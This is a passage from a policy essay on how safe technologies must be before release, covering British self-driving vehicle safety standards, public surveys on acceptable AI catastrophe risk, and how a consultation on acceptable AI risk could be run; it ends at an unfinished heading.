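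British regulators had some experience with software they couldn't fully test. In 1992 HSE explained that a computer program can receive far too many combinations of inputs to test them all. HSE let operators rely on software only to the extent that the evidence supported it. It would accept a claim that safety software failed no more than about once in 10,000 demands, and it required a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup. The same rule could apply to an AI model that runs part of a power grid, where engineers can install an independent shutdown system, but it is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download.

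The numerical limits don't transfer well to AI either. A reactor's danger is concentrated among its neighbours, so a limit on the risk to each of them keeps the total small. A widely used AI model could put almost everyone at risk. If all 8 billion people faced the highest risk HSE would tolerate from a large plant, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, 800,000 would be expected to die each year. Even the NRC's limit of 1 in 2 million for prompt deaths would allow 4,000 a year. An AI regulator that borrowed a limit for individuals would also need a limit on total harm, and would have to decide whether that total applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

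## Britain's consultations on how safe self-driving vehicles must be

In 2018 a British government unit asked the country's law reform bodies how to bring self-driving vehicles onto public roads safely (SCL, *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project*, 2022). Because AI software drives these vehicles, the law reform bodies had to ask how safe an AI system should be before its release. Parliament passed a law that gave an answer in 2024.

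The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020. They received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to the Law Commission. The government commissioned a separate dialogue with members of the public. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* reports that over 150 people in five places each attended three workshops in late 2018 to discuss their attitudes to self-driving vehicles.

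### Three possible standards

In their third paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked which of three safety standards was the most appropriate. They received 89 responses to this question, according to their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The table lists the standards from strictest to least strict.

| Standard | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
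| As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 |
| A variation on these, or a different approach | 38 |

The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone.

Respondents included developers, insurers, transport authorities and groups representing cyclists and motorcyclists. They all agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. Nobody argued that economic benefits could justify more injuries.

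Several developers warned against setting the initial standard too high. Five AI, which was developing self-driving software, thought a very strict standard might be impossible to meet, or to prove had been met, and would deny people the benefits in the meantime. Insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents preferred the careful-driver standard, partly because people would expect more from a machine than average driving. Transport for London found all three options too low, since it aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from the city's transport by 2041. Other respondents suggested improvements of 5% to 75% on human drivers, and one cited early research in which many people wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than ordinary ones.

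### Why the Commissions left the level to ministers

The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary set the standard, rather than choosing the most popular option, which led by only two responses. They reasoned that a thing is safe if people judge its remaining risks to be acceptable, and that this judgement depends on more than numbers, because people object more to risks that are new or imposed on them. They therefore concluded that the final decision was political and belonged to elected representatives. Most respondents agreed. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, called it "quintessentially a policy decision" for which politicians should be accountable.

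However, many respondents did not want politicians to judge individual vehicles. The Commissions proposed that ministers set the policy and that regulators apply it with expert help.

They also pointed out that self-driving vehicles would change how society deals with deaths on the road. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If software causes a death and the fleet still meets its safety standard, regulators may demand improvements, but the vehicles can normally stay on the road. Whoever sets the standard accepts some of those deaths in advance, which is a good reason for voters to be able to remove that person.

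The Commissions attached three conditions: the standard had to be measurable, self-driving vehicles had to cause fewer deaths and injuries than British drivers, and no group of road users should face greater risks than before.

### What Parliament decided

In a 2022 consultation, the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver. Among respondents, 56% supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

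The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write down the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines driving safely as driving to "an acceptably safe standard", and requires the transport secretary to have particular regard to the principles when assessing a vehicle.

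Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety on the statement of safety principles. The minister chooses the organisations and has no duty to ask the general public. But Parliament shares the decision, because the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

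The Act also limits what later consultations can change. The minister may set a standard higher than that of a careful driver, but not lower. Adopting the average driver's standard, the most popular option in the Commissions' consultation, would require a new Act.

### What the choice means in casualties

The Department for Transport counted 29,711 people killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, according to Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. Suppose that self-driving vehicles take over a tenth of all driving, and that human drivers would have had a tenth of those casualties on the same journeys, or about 2,970 a year. Each standard would then allow:

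| Standard | Deaths and serious injuries allowed each year |
|---|---|
| Equal to the average driver | 2,970 |
| 5% safer | 2,820 |
| Twice as strict as the average driver | 1,490 |
| 75% safer | 740 |
| A hundred times safer | 30 |

A standard requiring self-driving vehicles to be twice as safe as the average driver would allow nearly 1,500 fewer deaths and serious injuries a year than one requiring them to be only as safe. If deaths fell in proportion to serious injuries, the stricter standard would allow half as many deaths.

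Nobody knows where the careful and competent driver belongs in this table. The Commissions also mentioned that ministers could choose another benchmark, human drivers as a whole, excluding the harm caused by those who are unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or drunk. The limit would then be about 2,380 a year if those drivers caused a fifth of casualties, or about 1,780 if they caused two-fifths.

A strict standard could also lead to more deaths by delaying the vehicles. Suppose a vehicle 5% safer than the average driver is ready now, and one twice as safe as the average driver will take five more years. Over ten years, the first would prevent about 1,490 deaths and serious injuries and the second about 7,400, even after the delay. But if releasing the first vehicle helped its developer reach the higher level of safety within three years, the early release would prevent about 10,800. The case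 for a low initial standard therefore depends on whether vehicles improve faster once they are in use, and on whether regulators would raise the standard as the vehicles improved.

The comparison also has to cover the same kind of driving, because motorways are safer per mile than other roads. If human drivers have a third as many casualties per mile on motorways as on all roads, a self-driving car that stays on motorways and has half the national casualty rate would look twice as safe as a human driver, but it would be 50% more dangerous than human drivers on the same roads.

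### The consultations of 2025 and 2026

The government began work on the statement with a call for evidence that ran from June to September 2025. The call contained 39 questions about how to use the principles, describe the standard and measure safety. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. Safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and developers and manufacturers seven. No organisation that responded identified itself as a disability group.

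The questions on the safety standard covered the effects of setting it at the level of a careful driver or higher. Some respondents thought that level was too low for machines that never get tired, and that choosing it implied accepting the present number of casualties. Others considered it realistic. The summary doesn't include the number of respondents who held each view.

The Department also paid for six workshops in three places on what the public thought of the standard, because earlier consultations had shown that people found it unclear. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues reported that participants gave the standard moderate support, and more when they understood that it was set above the level of the average driver. Participants tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by accident statistics.

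On 17 June 2026 the government published a draft statement and invited anyone to comment by 9 September. In the consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport tells readers that they do not need technical expertise. It asks whether they agree that the standard should be that of a careful and competent driver, and what they would prefer instead. The OECD's consultation on AI thresholds and the EU's on its Code of Practice had no comparable question about a proposed level.

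The draft sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows. Its ten principles mostly describe how a vehicle should behave: it should obey traffic law, keep control, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, act predictably and stay within the limits of its design. The workshops seem to have had some influence on this focus on behaviour, since the Department cites their participants in support of it.

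The Department gives three main reasons for not setting a higher standard. It might delay the vehicles and their benefits, it would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard, and nobody has defined what a higher standard would be. The last reason is weak, because the Department also admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

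The paper's own evidence suggests that a higher standard may be achievable. It cites research by the American company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The Department cautions that the research covers one company in another country and that others may do worse. A standard that only Waymo could meet might also leave British passengers with a single supplier.

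### Why the draft has no number

The Commissions had wanted a measurable standard, and some people in both the call for evidence and the workshops suggested a numerical one. The Department declined, arguing that British trials are too small to produce statistically reliable results, that police collision records are patchy in some areas, and that casualty figures become available only after the minister has had to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

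These are strong objections to using a number before release. The Commissions cited a calculation that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it caused 20% fewer deaths than American drivers. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are less than 1% of that, but its result takes fewer miles to establish because it concerns serious injuries, which are more common than deaths, and because the reported improvement is much larger.

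The objections are weaker once many vehicles are in use, which is when the Commissions expected the standard to matter most. The Act requires the minister to monitor the vehicles and publish a report every year. The Department also intends to assess whether they are making British roads safer, which will require comparing them with human drivers anyway. Without a number set in advance, the minister will have more freedom to decide afterwards what counts as safe enough.

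techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* welcomed both the proposed level and the absence of numerical targets. techUK is a technology trade association, and it reported in October 2026 that the Department would now analyse the responses. The minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, had told Parliament that it would receive the final statement in 2027. The government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

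Passengers can already book self-driving taxis in London, with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). A pilot scheme under older laws also allows vehicles with no driver, provided they are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, as Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains. Officials are therefore applying the standard before Parliament has voted on the statement meant to explain it.

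### When the total falls but some people are worse off

A fleet could meet any of these standards and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers in a town kill or seriously injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists each year, and with self-driving vehicles those numbers become 20 and 50. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the risk rises by a quarter for pedestrians and cyclists, many of whom will never ride in the vehicles.

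This could affect many people. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries, compared with 575 car occupants. Respondents to the call for evidence also worried that sensors might miss small children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin.

Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries would accept the town's new figures, because 30 fewer people are hurt. But the pedestrians could object that they are being put at greater risk to make passengers safer, and that nobody asked them. A minister could avoid the conflict by requiring that no group be worse off, but this rule might exclude a vehicle that slightly raised the risk to motorcyclists even if it saved hundreds of lives.

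The call for evidence asked whether the statement should include a principle on equality and fairness, and 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered said yes. The draft therefore says that vehicles should improve safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. This is weaker than the Commissions' condition because it appears to allow a proportionate increase. The draft also doesn't define the groups, so a rise in deaths among blind pedestrians could go unnoticed if all pedestrians were treated as one group.

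Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's objections to the draft in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*. They thought asking vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounded weaker than the careful driver standard, and they wanted vehicles to take active steps to reduce risk rather than only seek to reduce it.

### Could regulators of general-purpose AI do the same?

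A human benchmark could work for some uses of general-purpose AI. A regulator might require a model that gives medical advice to make no more dangerous mistakes than a careful and competent doctor. The public can understand that comparison without knowing how the model works. But KPMG, the accountancy firm, told the Commissions that machines might need a higher standard because their errors can multiply. A popular model could repeat a wrong dose to thousands of people in a day, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. The benchmark also works poorly for the dangers in company safety frameworks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because there is no normal rate at which careful biologists do this to compare the model with.

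Regulators could also copy Britain's sequence of consultations, which first asked about several options, then proposed one, and then published a draft that people could criticise line by line. This has taken eight years so far, which did little harm while the vehicles weren't ready. Frontier models are already in use, so a government would probably need a provisional limit while it consulted.

Political responsibility would be the easiest part to copy for AI, since a minister can propose an acceptable level of risk and a parliament can vote on it. But one argument for national decisions is weaker for AI. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, told the Commissions that each country should decide for itself because traffic risks and expected benefits differ from place to place. A British minister who accepts a risk on British roads is answerable to most of the people who bear it, but a risk from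 a frontier model would also fall on people in other countries, who have no vote in Britain.

AI regulators also lack the measured baseline that makes the British standard possible. The Department has imperfect annual casualty figures for human drivers, but nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused with the help of AI, so a standard of "twice as safe as now" would have no clear meaning.

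A self-driving car also has a narrow purpose. The minister can authorise it for certain roads and conditions, and withdraw that permission if the car proves dangerous. A single general-purpose AI model, by contrast, may write code, advise patients and answer questions about viruses. A regulator could set separate standards for particular products, such as a medical assistant, but those standards would not restrain someone who used the underlying model for something else. If the developer had let people download the model, the regulator also could not reliably withdraw it.

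## Surveys and citizens' panels that put questions of AI risk to the public

Consultations mostly attract organisations and people who already follow a subject. When British officials called for evidence on self-driving vehicles in 2025, only 15 individuals responded. A survey can reach people who would never answer such a call, and a citizens' panel can give a few of them time to learn about the subject and debate it. Researchers have often surveyed the public about AI, but they nearly always ask how likely or how worrying a disaster is. The best studies of how much risk people would accept are about cars and older technologies.

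### Asking how safe a technology should be

Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer which risks people accept. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also said how much safer each one would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable.

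*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, describes a study in which participants thought most existing risks were too high but would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. The paper reports that lay people in that study and one from 2016 wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower.

The 1978 sample was small, and members of a civic group may not think like everyone else. An answer like "five times safer" is hard to turn into a limit because it depends on how dangerous the person believes the technology is now. Someone who thinks a machine kills 10,000 people a year and wants it to be five times safer would accept 2,000 deaths a year. If the machine actually kills 1,000, it already meets that standard.

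Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, reduced this problem by giving people figures. Interviewers approached people in parks, bus stations, shopping malls and similar places in China, and the researchers analysed 499 responses. Respondents first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. One group then rated a series of yearly risks of death from ordinary cars, ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the other rated the same risks from self-driving cars. The options for each risk were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

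The researchers inferred how much safer people wanted self-driving cars to be, rather than asking them directly. They compared the levels of risk that an equal share of each group would accept. If half of one group accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers, and half of the other accepted only 1 in 500,000 from self-driving cars, the researchers would infer that people wanted self-driving cars to be five times as safe.

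Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table compares the yearly risks of death that half of each group would accept with the actual risk on the roads at the time.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

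On average across several rates of acceptance, Korean respondents wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in terms of deaths, and Chinese respondents wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe. The two countries' similar answers are encouraging, although people who agree to be interviewed in a shopping mall don't represent a whole country.

The same responses also support a much stricter standard. The risk that half of the Koreans would accept from self-driving cars was 38 times lower than the actual risk on Korean roads. In China it was 376 times lower. Even from ordinary cars, half of the Chinese respondents would accept only about a ninetieth of the risk they already lived with. They may have been tolerating that risk in order to get around without finding it acceptable, a distinction HSE also made.

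Liu, Yang and Xu make a similar distinction. They suggest that a self-driving car's risk would be tolerable if the car were four to five times as safe as a human-driven one, and broadly acceptable if the risk were about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads. A regulator who wanted a single number from the survey would have to choose between these two thresholds.

The regulator would also have to decide what share of people must accept a risk before it counts as acceptable. The table uses half, but the survey doesn't show that half is the right share. If each tenfold cut in risk persuaded another 20 people in every 100, requiring 80% acceptance instead of 50% would make the limit about 32 times stricter.

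Distrust seems to explain part of the demand for extra safety. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car that was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable because they trusted the car less, rather than because they felt more fear or dread. Someone who doubts an official safety figure may ask for a stricter limit in case the figure is misleading. If they came to trust the figure, they might want a different limit without any change in their values.

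### The missing survey on AI catastrophe

Searches found no good survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked people what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The closest match was a website, *Should we build ASI*, which lets anyone vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence. In its scenario, building it has a 90% chance of leading to a utopia in which all diseases are cured and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance of killing every human being.

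This poll does ask about acceptable risk and states what people would get in return, but it tests only one level of risk. Someone who votes no to a 10% chance of extinction might accept 1%, one in a million, or no risk at all. To find the highest risk people would accept, a researcher would have to vary the odds, as the car studies did. The reward also matters, because some people who would accept these odds for a utopia might refuse them for a better chatbot and a slightly larger economy. And since anyone can vote, the result would describe the site's visitors, not the public.

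### Why forecasts don't reveal acceptable risk

In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that the average answer would be 26%, but that half of adults would answer about 15% or less. The most common answer was about 1%, and around 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

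All these figures can be true at once. For example, if ten people answered 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 82, the average would be 26, the median 15 and the most common answer 1. The three most pessimistic answers would make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Rethink Priorities itself warned that the average could mislead and that it was better to show the whole distribution.

These figures are estimates of how likely extinction is, not of how much risk people would accept. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at 15%, while one thinks an end to disease is worth that risk and the other would refuse even a 0.1% chance. Someone who answered 1% might still find that risk outrageous.

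How much attention people want AI risk to get is not a reliable measure of how much of that risk they accept. In the same poll, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. Some who disagreed thought that other problems were more urgent. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said that AI would remain under our control. These are mostly disagreements about the facts or about timing, and people can hold them without agreeing to run the risk.

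Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

The poll shows that believing in the danger from AI has little effect on which issues voters call their top ones. That isn't enough to conclude that they "don't care", or that a quarter of American voters accept a likely extinction. Voters could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay the rent may put the cost of living first while still wanting strict limits on AI. Voters may also doubt that any candidate would do much about AI.

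### Words, numbers and very small risks

Answers about AI risk depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, with answer options in words rather than percentages. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50. An earlier YouGov poll set no time limit and found that 17% considered extinction from AI "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely".

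People's answers in words and in numbers don't match up well either. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, about 66% of adults chose "not at all likely", yet in June only about 13% would have chosen zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference. But some people probably use "not at all likely" for a risk that they would put at several per cent if asked for a number, a level that an aviation regulator would consider enormous.

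Other wording effects can be just as large. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth University had found only 9% a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people picture something more frightening, and had offered fewer answer options. When Rethink Priorities told people that some technology leaders opposed a pause in AI research, 51% supported a pause, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. But one version of YouGov's question also mentioned opposition, so mentioning it can't fully explain the difference.

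The order of questions may also matter. YouGov noted that its own polls on the end of humanity differed in this way. In one, it asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and did not ask whether AI would become more intelligent than people. A respondent who has just considered asteroids and nuclear war may judge AI differently from one who has just thought about superhuman machines.

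People also tend to give high probabilities for many kinds of danger. GovAI's *Appendix C* lists Americans' average estimates of how likely 15 global risks were, including water crises, terrorist attacks and harmful consequences of AI. The averages ranged from 45% to 69%, with AI tied for the lowest. Some respondents may have thought these events about as likely as not, while others may have answered 50% because they had no idea. A pollster can't tell which from the number alone.

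The choice of answer ranges matters even more when a survey asks about acceptable risk, because the limits that regulators use are so small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that offered seven ranges for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the lowest of which was "under 5%". That range was reasonable for a forecast, but it would group a person who says 4% with one who says one in a billion, though their answers differ by a factor of 40 million.

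The car studies suggest that people can handle smaller numbers if the question is clear. Respondents read, for example, that one person in every 10,000 would die each year, and acceptance fell steadily as the risk rose. However, each person saw a series of risks, which made it easy to be consistent. Someone who saw only the risk of 1 in 10,000 might have given much the same answer for 1 in 100,000.

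The format is also hard to use for extinction. Respondents can picture a one in 10,000 risk of dying on the road as one person in a crowd, but in an extinction either everyone dies or no one does. The pollster would have to describe one disastrous year in 10,000, or 10,000 imaginary worlds, and it isn't obvious that people would respond to these in the same way.

### What people want in return

A survey question can make any AI risk look unacceptable by mentioning only danger, or acceptable by mentioning only cures and wealth. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures perceived benefits and perceived risks separately because they need not be opposites. For example, someone can believe both that AI will help humanity deal with threats to its existence and that AI is one of those threats.

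Specialists and the public may differ more about the benefits of AI than about its harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and compared their answers with British public surveys. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of the researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Among the public, 36% saw no way AI could have a positive effect on people's lives; fewer than 1% of researchers agreed. Any disagreement between the two groups about an acceptable level of risk might therefore come from different expectations of the benefits.

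O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because a single number hides uncertainty and the choice of question determines which dangers count. When they let researchers name what worried them most, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. This is a useful warning that survey results depend on who chooses the subject. But each researcher named only their greatest worry, so the other 97% may still consider such a threat unacceptable.

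Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to mobilise the public. They argue that public concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health instead of extinction. The same effect could distort opinion surveys, because a questionnaire that begins with jobs might produce more concern about AI in general than one that begins with extinction.

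Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents both sides more fully than most recent polls. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the results. Respondents read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, and judged reasons for and against developing it. For example, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while 64% thought the possibility of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to.

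A majority (56%) thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, or that nobody should develop it until people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. For AI that far exceeds human ability, 64% held one of these views, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 17% were happy with the development of expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and only 16% were happy with either approach for the more capable AI.

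These results come closer to measuring acceptable risk than a forecast does, because they are about the conditions on which people would allow the technology. But the phrase "made safe" appears where a specific limit should be. One person might call a model safe if it had a one in a million yearly chance of causing a disaster, and another might want certainty, which no engineer can offer, yet both would give the same answer.

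Some answers may also be mistakes. About 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Perhaps they thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but they could easily have misread the scale, which ran from a very good reason not to develop it to a very bad one.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems by making people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations, three each for AI at work, in policing and in war, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks. The regulations varied at random in three ways:

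- They would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write them.
- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices. Safety mattered most. People chose regulations that promoted safety 12 percentage points more often than those that promoted innovation, or about 56% to 44%. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both regulations had the same aim, which pulls the figures towards 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety option about 60% of the time, a clear preference that still leaves about 40% of choices going to innovation.

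The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and they varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred that firms write the rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. In China the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant. Well-educated, well-paid people in professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, so a consultation that hears mainly from them may understate the public's preference for safety.

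The study shows whether people prefer safety or innovation when the two compete. But it didn't quantify the safety each regulation offered, so a person who chose safety all nine times might accept a 1% chance of disaster or refuse a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Who answers

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* reports answers from the first 14,866 people to complete a web questionnaire that accompanies a book about AI. It has more respondents than Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, but they aren't a representative sample, because most of them came across the book or its website and wanted to give their opinion.

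Kestin and Soares collected figures that show how much agreement can depend on who is asked. Several surveys have used the exact wording of the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of American voters polled agreed with it, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Of 89 people who attended a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93% agreed before the talk began. AI had advanced a good deal between the first survey and the last, but much of the gap surely comes from who chose to attend.

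Organisers of citizens' panels usually choose people by lot and pay them for their time. Because people can refuse the invitation, organisers often adjust the final group to match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The group may still have a larger share of people who like meetings than the population does.

### Company exercises and citizens' panels on AI

AI companies have run exercises of this kind, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. The company's sample questions included how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes and when it should give medical or legal advice. OpenAI said the results would not bind it. In 2025 it had about 1,000 people in several countries judge chatbot answers, then changed parts of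 the document that describes how its models should behave.

In a 2023 exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

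Meta's Community Forum, run with Stanford University in the same year, involved more discussion. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered a questionnaire before and after. The topics included which sources a chatbot should rely on and how human it should seem. Meta could decide what to do with the results.

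The question about medical advice comes closest to addressing acceptable risk. To say when a chatbot may advise a sick person, people have to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer. But they could reasonably answer "only with a warning to see a doctor" without saying how many wrong answers would be too many. The Collective Intelligence Project also worked with OpenAI in 2023 to survey about 1,000 Americans on what mattered most to them in making AI safe. Their answers could help a company decide which risks to work on first, but not when a risk was low enough to release a model.

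Public bodies and charities have asked citizens' panels broader questions. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss the place of AI in Europe. In Britain, a charity-run People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the public to events around the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and published their recommendations. Politicians did not have to follow either group's advice, and neither group was asked to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

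Companies have reason to prefer questions about AI behaviour to questions about acceptable risk, because the answers are easier to act on. Anthropic could add a principle about disability rights without delaying Claude. If a panel had said that a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack was too high, the company might have had to postpone a model or explain why it was ignoring the panel.

### How far discussion changes people's answers

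Rethink Priorities worried that its polls might record "pseudo-opinions", answers that people invent on the spot about something they have never considered. If so, a good discussion might change those answers a great deal. There is little direct evidence of how discussion changes opinions about AI catastrophe, and the clearest before-and-after figures come from the Harvard talk.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares had 89 people's answers to the same questionnaire from before and after the event, and matched each person's two sets of answers.

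The average estimate of the chance of extinction, or something nearly as bad, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but only because the questionnaire used wide ranges and the middle person moved from one to the next. 61% of people gave the same answer as before. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

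An hour was therefore enough to move many newcomers' forecasts towards the speaker's view. It is hard to say whether they had learned something or simply found him persuasive, because nobody on stage argued the opposite case as a convinced opponent would, the speaker helped to write the study, and no comparison group heard a different talk. People also became more confident, which would be less welcome if the account they heard was unbalanced.

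Differences between well-informed and badly informed people don't show how a balanced discussion would affect people's views either. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 79% of those who did best in a quiz on what AI can already do thought potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who did worst. That might suggest that learning makes people more cautious, but people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to support unrestricted development, with 46% in favour, compared with 39% of those who did worst in the quiz.

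The British government's workshops on self-driving vehicles offer better evidence about acceptable risk, although they were small and concerned a simpler machine. Support for the proposed standard grew once participants understood how strict it was, without their having to change their values. An ordinary poll would have recorded their initial misunderstanding as opposition.

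## How a consultation on acceptable AI risk could be organised

Nobody appears to have run a full consultation on acceptable AI risk, but governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed most of its parts. An organiser would need to choose a convener, set the question, recruit participants, brief them, collect their judgements, publish a reply and decide in advance when to ask again.

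### Choosing a convener

The convener writes the question and picks the briefing material, so it shouldn't gain or lose money from the answer. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the acceptable risk level, so a regulator is the obvious convener, but regulators depend on people with a stake in the outcome. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compare consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and observe that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it.

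A university or an independent commission could run the consultation and leave the regulator to decide what to do with the results. Britain did something similar when the Law Commissions consulted on self-driving vehicles and left the safety standard to ministers.

In a Swiss survey reported by EPFL (2025), a technical university, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. These figures are only a rough guide to whom people might trust to run a consultation, which is a different job from developing AI. A university may also take research money from AI developers. Any convener would need a budget fixed in advance, a public record of its funding, and the right to publish its report without anyone's approval.

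### Fixing the question and the promise

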